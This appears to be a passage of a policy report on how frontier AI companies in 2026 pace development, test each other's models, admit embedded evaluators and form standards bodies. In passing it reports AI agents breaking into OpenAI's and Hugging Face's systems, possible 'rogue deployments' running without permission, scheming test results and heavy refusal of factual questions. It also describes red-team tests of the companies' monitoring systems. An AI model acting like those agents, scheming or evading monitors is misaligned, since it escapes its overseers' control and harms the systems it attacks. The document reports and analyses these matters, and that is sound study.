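| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Yes |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing, and three rivals agree | Not by itself |
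| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI writes safety cases before big training runs | Possibly |
| 23 September | Altman tells the UN Security Council that OpenAI will slow down | Not by itself |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | No visible slowdown |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | No visible slowdown |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | No |
| 30 November | Amodei asks for legal speed limits | Not by itself |

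OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's August measures, and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving safety work enough time rather than setting a fixed delay.

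OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and any company would want to repair those before carrying on. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI will accept a real setback to deal with a danger to itself, but not necessarily that it would do so for a danger to everyone. It was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by 17 November, so the pause delayed its release by little more than three months at most.

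Anthropic did not pause in August, and it gained business customers over the autumn. Nobody knows how much OpenAI's pause contributed to that. A company considering a pause may still conclude from OpenAI's revenue that slowing down alone would hurt its business.

*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards. Amodei also appealed for global cooperation, while Trump said that the United States "rejects" it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Any frontier developer would find it hard to meet a standard that allows no catastrophic risk. Altman's promise to slow down is also hard to check, because outsiders can see when OpenAI releases a model but not when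 it would otherwise have released it.

The November releases are therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than they look. Pacing, as both men defined it, allows new models, and flagship models take so long to prepare that a slowdown begun in September might not affect release dates until 2027. Still, in the first eleven weeks, none of the four companies visibly gave up anything to its rivals because of what they had agreed.

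If safety work was the real reason OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, the decision was a commercial sacrifice. But the company may also have had doubts about listing in the same season as a rival that was doing better. Anthropic's listing gave it many new shareholders who will watch its revenue every quarter. How much they increase the pressure to race depends on how much say they get. A listing also raises money for computing power, which Anthropic could use to train faster.

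### The criticism and the replies

Karpf, who expected Anthropic to go public, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to business, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing that Amodei wants governments to require, so a mandate would cost its competitors more. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

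His prediction has some support, since in February, seven months before the essay, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. Anthropic might also like pacing because its model is ahead, and the companies would stay in the same order if they all slowed by the same proportion. But a plan can benefit its author and still be good for everyone else, and a leader that refused to propose a slowdown would hardly be more reassuring. The better test is whether Anthropic would accept a limit that made it lose the lead, but nobody has yet offered it one.

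On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also point to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

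Such a mixed group is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what they want it to do, because some of them would presumably dislike a slowdown more than the race. The statement may also wrongly teach companies to avoid promising a pause so that they can't break the promise, since Anthropic attracted much of this criticism because it had promised more than its rivals.

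In his second essay, twelve days later, Amodei answers both criticisms. He denies that the "race to the top" means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in trying to lead the field without speeding it up. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely.

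That last promise is hard to rely on, since Anthropic alone would decide what it believed. His reply to the charge of racing is only partly convincing, because a company's motive for staying in front does not change the pressure its releases put on everyone else.

The essay also makes a concrete proposal. Amodei outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
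- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier more generally

He says Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to make them formal. In September, he had ranked a speed limit on self-improving AI among the hardest things for the United States and its adversaries to agree on. A law for American companies would be easier to pass than a treaty, but the president, who has called the danger a hoax, would have to sign it.

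The speed limits could matter more than their narrow wording suggests. They would leave companies free to compete on customers, prices and most kinds of progress, but would restrict the stage at which a company's AI, by improving itself, might quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one. In Han and colleagues' simulations, long races favoured safe developers more than short races did. A limit that prevented a sudden leap would make the AI race more like those long races, even if rivals trusted each other no more than before.

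### Whether safety outweighs the race

The first of the seven conditions is that the goal is compelling. By December 2026 developers had accepted weeks of delay, large computing bills and outsiders in their offices. OpenAI had also put off a share sale, which it said was at least partly for safety. These sacrifices are greater than any known to have resulted from the White House or Seoul pledges, so the goal seems to have become more compelling since 2024. But no developer had knowingly given up its place in the race for the sake of the goal, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a slowdown, slowed down the least.

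That does not settle what the companies would do if they could all slow down together, because none has been offered a joint slowdown that was lawful and verifiable. Each may be declining to slow down because it expects the others to race, as in a stag hunt, or because it would race whatever they did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Its conduct since September would look the same either way. Altman's readiness to start without a waiver and Amodei's request for binding limits are mild evidence for the stag hunt, since a company that wanted to race regardless would have little reason to ask for a law that stopped it, unless it expected the law to protect its lead.

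The condition that the contest be suspended is not met, because the four companies still compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and did so harder than ever in November. Under Amodei's plan, they would keep competing for the same prizes at a lower speed. The adults at Robbers Cave decided when the tournament ended, but the AI companies could not lawfully agree to end their contest. Only governments can impose a limit on all of them at once, and Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year.

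## Rivals testing each other's models and admitting the same outside evaluators

Rival developers can test each other's models without an act of Congress. In the summer of 2025, more than a year before their chief executives called for a slower pace, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results at the same time. This is the clearest example so far of a joint task between rival AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and one evaluator, METR, has agreements with both. If these arrangements let each company check how careful the other is, they would remove one of the main reasons for racing.

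### The exchange of 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some filters outside the models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI used Claude through a public API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model. The exchange covered only models that were already on sale.

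OpenAI first tested whether Claude would follow its instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while the user tried tricks such as asking for an acrostic that spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's trained safeguards, though in one scenario the gap disappeared once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader.

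The two companies' models differed most on questions designed to test whether a model invents facts. Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was still low. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented facts more often.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model lies, underperforms on purpose or pursues goals of its own. It used 13 scenarios from Apollo Research, and average scheming rates stayed below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Letting a model reason before it answered did not always reduce scheming, and Opus 4 schemed more when it reasoned first.

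Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in long simulated conversations for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment. OpenAI's o3 did best, and VentureBeat describes it as better aligned than Claude. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and even gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

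OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from these comparisons. Each company knew its own models better, and the tests were deliberately hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

### What each side gave and learned

For the exchange, each company gave up some researchers' time, relaxed filters and risked having a competitor publish its faults. Publishing together reduced that risk, since neither company had to go first and hope that the other would follow. The faults were also becoming outdated. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, and its report on 27 August described GPT-5's improvements on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had found.

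In return, each company got tests it had not thought of. Designing these simulations involves so many choices that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas, as Anthropic put it in a passage VentureBeat quotes. Anthropic's tests included some on whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and "spirituality and gratitude", which OpenAI called specialised domains. A company's own tests also tend to reflect failures it has already seen. OpenAI's staff had found some of their trickiest conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude resisted these slightly better than o3 did when OpenAI's staff replayed them.

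The task was joint only in a weak sense, because the two teams mainly worked separately and then swapped results. OpenAI could have run most of its tests on Claude as an ordinary customer, with the filters on. This makes the teams more like the West Bengal factory workers whose jobs needed little coordination and whose attitudes did not change. Nobody measured how the researchers felt about each other afterwards. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers warmly in its report, but any goodwill among the researchers had evidently not spread to the two chief executives, who would not take each other's hands on a stage in New Delhi six months later.

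The exchange succeeded in that both companies finished it, published unflattering results and praised the idea. It is less clear whether the exchange made any model safer. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so it might have made the same improvements without the exchange.

### A dispute in the same weeks

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the two reports came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. An Anthropic spokesman called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*), which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for standard benchmarking and to improve safety.

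Both companies' accounts can be partly true, because the same comparison can serve both purposes. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and on how they handled requests involving self-harm and defamation. An engineer who learns how a rival's model handles dangerous requests also learns something about how good the model is. Anthropic kept OpenAI's access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so it thought it could separate the two uses, at least roughly.

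The joint work continued after this quarrel, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on something small while still competing. Worchel's students had also worked well together before they knew who had won. But neither company had to hold back a product, and Anthropic protected its commercial interest as soon as it thought the testing had become competitive.

### From testing each other to sharing an inspector

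OpenAI hoped for "future iterations" of the exchange and suggested that shared testing tools would make them easier. It also said that independent evaluators, such as the American and British governments' AI institutes, were especially useful for this. Since then, the best-documented growth has come from third parties that examine several rivals.

Tests of finished models, like those in the exchange, miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and habits, which testers can't examine from outside. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

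For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

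METR has also run adversarial tests on the systems that two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its work, one employee spent three weeks probing Anthropic's system in a test published in March. In October, METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's system, done by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research. Both tests found new weaknesses.

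This is a longer series of tasks than the single exchange of 2025, so it partly meets the condition that joint work be repeated. But each company works with METR rather than with its rivals, so any trust that builds up is between that company and METR. At Robbers Cave, by contrast, the boys themselves had to pull on the rope together.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information and give the public their conclusions. Six METR employees now have Anthropic's equipment, a workspace and access to its internal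 tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The main change was in what METR may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an August document for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

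OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Two have described their terms in some detail. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its team will look for models that try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check on whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough to catch deception and manipulation.

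| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Models that subvert their controls in training, testing and internal use | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
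| Freedom to publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and bar results on models it has not released |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report publicly which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can also take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

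Altman had promised evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

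In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. Still, the fuller access Anthropic gave evaluators put some pressure on OpenAI to open up, much as the "race to the top" predicts. OpenAI copied the idea within two months but left out some of the demanding parts.

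### Companies that choose their own inspectors

Four days after Amodei's September essay, Gyges (2026), a critic of the industry, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it inspects and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Conflict-of-interest rules would disqualify an accountant with such ties from auditing a company.

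METR's description of its four-company pilot supports much of this. METR wrote that it gave every participant the option to withdraw without the public knowing, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Lack of money is probably not the main cause, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy access to a company that doesn't want to admit it.

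However, METR has repeatedly published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised, among other things, the small sample and leading framing of the company's staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Evaluators can also disclose when a redaction has affected their conclusions, so a company that redacts a lot attracts attention.

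This record is stronger evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic than that it has power over the company. The record also includes only published reviews, and under the older terms Anthropic could have vetoed a review without the public ever seeing it. More importantly, METR has so far judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, so the company has not had to choose between METR's advice and a big release. INPO's reviewers had the backing of the insurer and the federal regulator when a utility resisted. If METR told Anthropic to stop training a model, METR could publish its opinion, but Anthropic could then end the arrangement.

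### What one rival can learn about another

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its own rules, which METR (2026) outlined in February, bar it from privately telling either company whether the other is keeping its word. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Staff should not comment on a developer based on non-public information. They should avoid even confirming that METR lacks access to something, because that would also reveal information.

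These rules are necessary, since no developer would admit an inspector who might carry its secrets to a competitor. But under them, METR can tell OpenAI only what it tells everyone about Anthropic, after Anthropic has removed what it wants to hide. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

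Anthropic therefore most wants to keep the evidence from the companies with the strongest interest in checking it. American utilities avoided this problem because they had few secrets from each other and could lend their own engineers to INPO. An AI developer has to accept METR's conclusion about a rival without seeing the evidence for it.

METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, and NPR links the assessment to calls for regulation and to new concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors. Such conclusions can be useful without the evidence if people trust the evaluator. But METR was assessing how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is almost exactly what a speed limit would have to restrict, and it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A speed limit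 needs a measure that an inspector can report in a sentence, and nobody has one yet.

Delay is another problem. METR published its judgement on the models that Anthropic had in July more than three and a half months later, in November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays like that can undo a slowdown. A company that broke a promise to slow down would also break it first in unreleased models, and Transluce may publish nothing about those. OpenAI's other assessors might be able to report on them, but rivals can't count on it.

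So the condition that each side can see whether the other does its part is only partly met. Rivals can see who has admitted inspectors, on what terms, and what those inspectors conclude in general. That is much more than they could see in 2024, when the Seoul pledges had no inspectors. They still cannot see each other's training plans, and METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its pilot. Avoiding comparisons may help keep rivals participating, since Deschamps and Brown found that groups doing comparable work tend to look for ways to come out ahead, but it also withholds information that a conditional cooperator needs.

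The companies could help by agreeing in advance on a few questions, such as whether each had kept to an agreed limit on a training run, and letting the evaluator publish a yes or no answer to each question by a fixed date. METR's rules already allow more leeway in official statements than in conversation. The evaluators would also need to use the same tests at each company, and METR's two attacks on monitoring systems are the closest example so far. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

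Even under the present rules, sharing METR as an evaluator gives OpenAI and Anthropic first-hand evidence of how far to trust its findings about each other. OpenAI, for example, knows how hard METR pushed and how much it found when it tested OpenAI's own monitoring. This works only if METR gets similar access at both companies, and in December 2026 it seemed to have considerably more at Anthropic.

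## The Frontier Model Forum, the planned standards body and the White House Accord

METR connects Anthropic and OpenAI only indirectly and cannot compel either of them. Developers deal with each other directly in the Frontier Model Forum, created in 2023, and would also do so in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

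Sherif's distinction between contact, shared tasks and legal sanctions suggests asking whether the Forum, the planned standards body and the Accord each provide a place to meet, a way to do work that no company can do alone, or rules that somebody enforces.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, five days after promising the Biden administration that they would set up or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. It admits only companies that build frontier models and can show a commitment to safety.

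Most of the Forum's public output is advice that members can ignore, including reports on testing models for dangerous abilities, setting danger thresholds and using outside assessors. The founders and several philanthropists also created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information of three kinds:

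- flaws in models or safeguards that an attacker could exploit
- threats, such as attempts to break into a company's systems or tamper with its models
- new abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone to build a weapon

Sharing warnings about attackers is the closest the Forum comes to a joint task. An attacker whom one company bans can move to another company's model, and the second company will be slower to spot him if nobody warns it. No member can solve that problem alone. Solving it also requires little sacrifice, because a company that sends a warning can go on selling its model as before, much like airlines that pool their safety records.

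The members keep what they share confidential, so outsiders know little about it and can't tell whether the agreement produces warnings every day or a handful a year. The exchange that has attracted most attention concerned Chinese companies copying American models, which threatens the members' sales as well as public safety. There is good reason for the secrecy, since a published list of working attacks would help criminals. But the Forum has no equivalent of the crash statistics that airlines can cite as evidence that pooling information works.

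Members also cannot share information about problems they have not noticed. OpenAI did not realise what its agents were doing until after the attack on Hugging Face, so a duty to warn rivals would probably not have helped anyone before then.

The Forum's six member companies in 2025 did not include xAI (now SpaceXAI), France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere or any Chinese developer. xAI's absence matters most for racing among the American companies. Members have less contact with outsiders than with each other, so it is harder for them to judge whether a competitor clause applies to an outsider.

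The Forum is more than a place to meet, because its members have at least one real task in common, but it does little to bind them. A member that shares nothing seems to risk only annoying the others.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The proposal came two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so it was not a response to the public alarm that followed. Hassabis wanted the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, and preferred this to a new federal agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an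 AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

For a while the government seemed likely to take part. On 23 July, three policy specialists argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. The White House went as far as drafting an executive order.

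The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg had also advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). These accounts are compatible, since opposition from two such powerful executives would have made it easier for officials who were already doubtful to say no.

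The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were already discussing such a body when Amodei published his September essay. By 24 September they had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

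### What the Standards Authority would do

The planned body's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The last job would fill a gap, since the companies that signed the Seoul commitments set no common threshold for danger and wrote safety frameworks that varied widely in completeness.

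As of September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

The certification of auditors could matter more than it sounds, because the Authority could have auditors check only procedures, as the chemical industry did, or have them measure what the models do.

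The planned standards body would also need people independent of the companies, and the field is small. The working group has discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. METR would presumably be one of the auditors that need a certificate, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Candidates for the top jobs include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group had not yet formally approached some of these people.

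### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members, which is why it appeals to an industry wary of a federal agency. But it gets its power from the government in three ways.

The Securities Exchange Act makes membership compulsory for almost any firm that trades securities for the public, so a firm that resigns in protest also gives up that business.

FINRA inspects its members' books and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

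The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA by approving most of its rules before they take effect, inspecting it and hearing appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by federal law | Undecided, with no law behind it |
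| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | None announced |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
| Coverage | More than 3,000 firms, most of them small | Developers of frontier models, with the definition still to come |

The plan therefore copies FINRA's private structure and industry funding, but not the features that make brokers obey its rules. Stan notes that the reports describe no enforcement powers for the new body. Even if it gained some, they would be weak without compulsory membership, because a company could escape a penalty by leaving.

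The two-developer example shows how weak a fine is when a member can resign with little loss. When each developer would lose 200 in the disaster, racing against a careful rival leaves a developer 20 better off, so a penalty has to exceed 20 before a truce can hold. Suppose the Authority sets a fine of 25, but a member that resigns loses only 5 in reputation. The developer would resign and race, and end up 15 better off. A broker that resigned from FINRA would lose its whole business, which is why FINRA can fine one $57 million and expect to be paid.

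Government supervision also makes it harder for the biggest firms to write rules that suit themselves, and it gives FINRA some protection against antitrust suits. Three AI companies setting standards on their own would lack that protection.

The Authority could still rely on others to enforce its standards, as the nuclear utilities' institute relies on the federal regulator and the industry's insurer. The nearest equivalent in AI may be California, which can already fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the Authority's standards into their frameworks, breaking a standard would also break state law. The fine would be tiny for companies this large, but the embarrassment of a public finding by the state might hurt them more.

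In early December 2026 the Authority was still a plan. Until it exists, the companies have only a series of meetings about setting a common standard. That task is more clearly joint than anything the Forum does, since no developer can do it alone, and the three companies' models lead the rankings.

The main doubt concerns developers other than the three organisers. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be evaluated in the first round, though they might be later if their models become capable enough. SpaceXAI isn't an organiser either. If one of these companies released a dangerous model, the Authority's standards would not stop it, and the organisers' own competitor clauses would give at least some of them an excuse to relax their safeguards.

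### The White House Accord

The companies missing from the Standards Authority did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives, and six companies agreed to the accord. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for SpaceX (which owns SpaceXAI), and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

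Zuckerberg drafted the accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Huang helped to gather support. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. So two executives who had opposed a new regulator organised the alternative. They may have wanted to prevent something stricter, or they may have thought a voluntary text was all that the whole industry would accept, which is roughly how Zuckerberg described it to reporters.

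The Accord fits on one page. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out what each company should have:

- internal controls that track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check that it behaves as required and can stop it from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an outside auditor to check that they work
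- an independent committee of the board to read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes problems

Several of the signatories already did much of this. The Accord contained no dates in September, but the companies accepted some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

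| What each company has agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

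The promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023 because they have dates, such as the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company chooses its own auditor, writes its own minimum standards, and has only to "aim" for the board meeting, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI has already presented the four assessors it admitted in November as part of fulfilling the Accord, so it may consider itself to have met the auditor requirement before the deadline was set.

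### What follows a breach

The Accord sets no penalty and adds only that the government might one day turn the steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act anyway, because it can pursue companies that deceive the public. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the seven companies could face such a case if they broke their public pledges to the Biden administration. The same reasoning should apply to the Accord. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), writes that the FTC has cut back its enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that allegedly make false statements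 about their products' capabilities.

So a company would take a legal risk by falsely claiming to have an auditor, but not by hiring an undemanding one, because its claim would then be true. Even if the claim were false, the FTC would have to be willing to bring a case against a company whose chief executive had just signed a document alongside the president.

The critics concentrate on this weakness. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, says in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that self-regulation by big technology companies has been "a proven failure". The chemical industry's record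 before 2005 supports the critics. Others think voluntary steps are a reasonable way to begin. In October, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute assessed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some of the leading companies. He considers it a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono, 2026).

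### Whether the Accord is joint

The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is almost the opposite of a joint goal in Sherif's sense, because a company can hire an auditor, form a team and convene its board without its rivals' help, and doing so may make its own models safer whatever the others do. The only joint element is a promise to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, which overlaps with the Standards Authority's intended role.

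The Accord asks little, and in return it includes all five leading American developers, whereas the Forum lacked xAI and the Authority has only three organisers. That could be useful later, because a regular meeting that Musk and Zuckerberg already attend would be the natural place to discuss a stricter standard.

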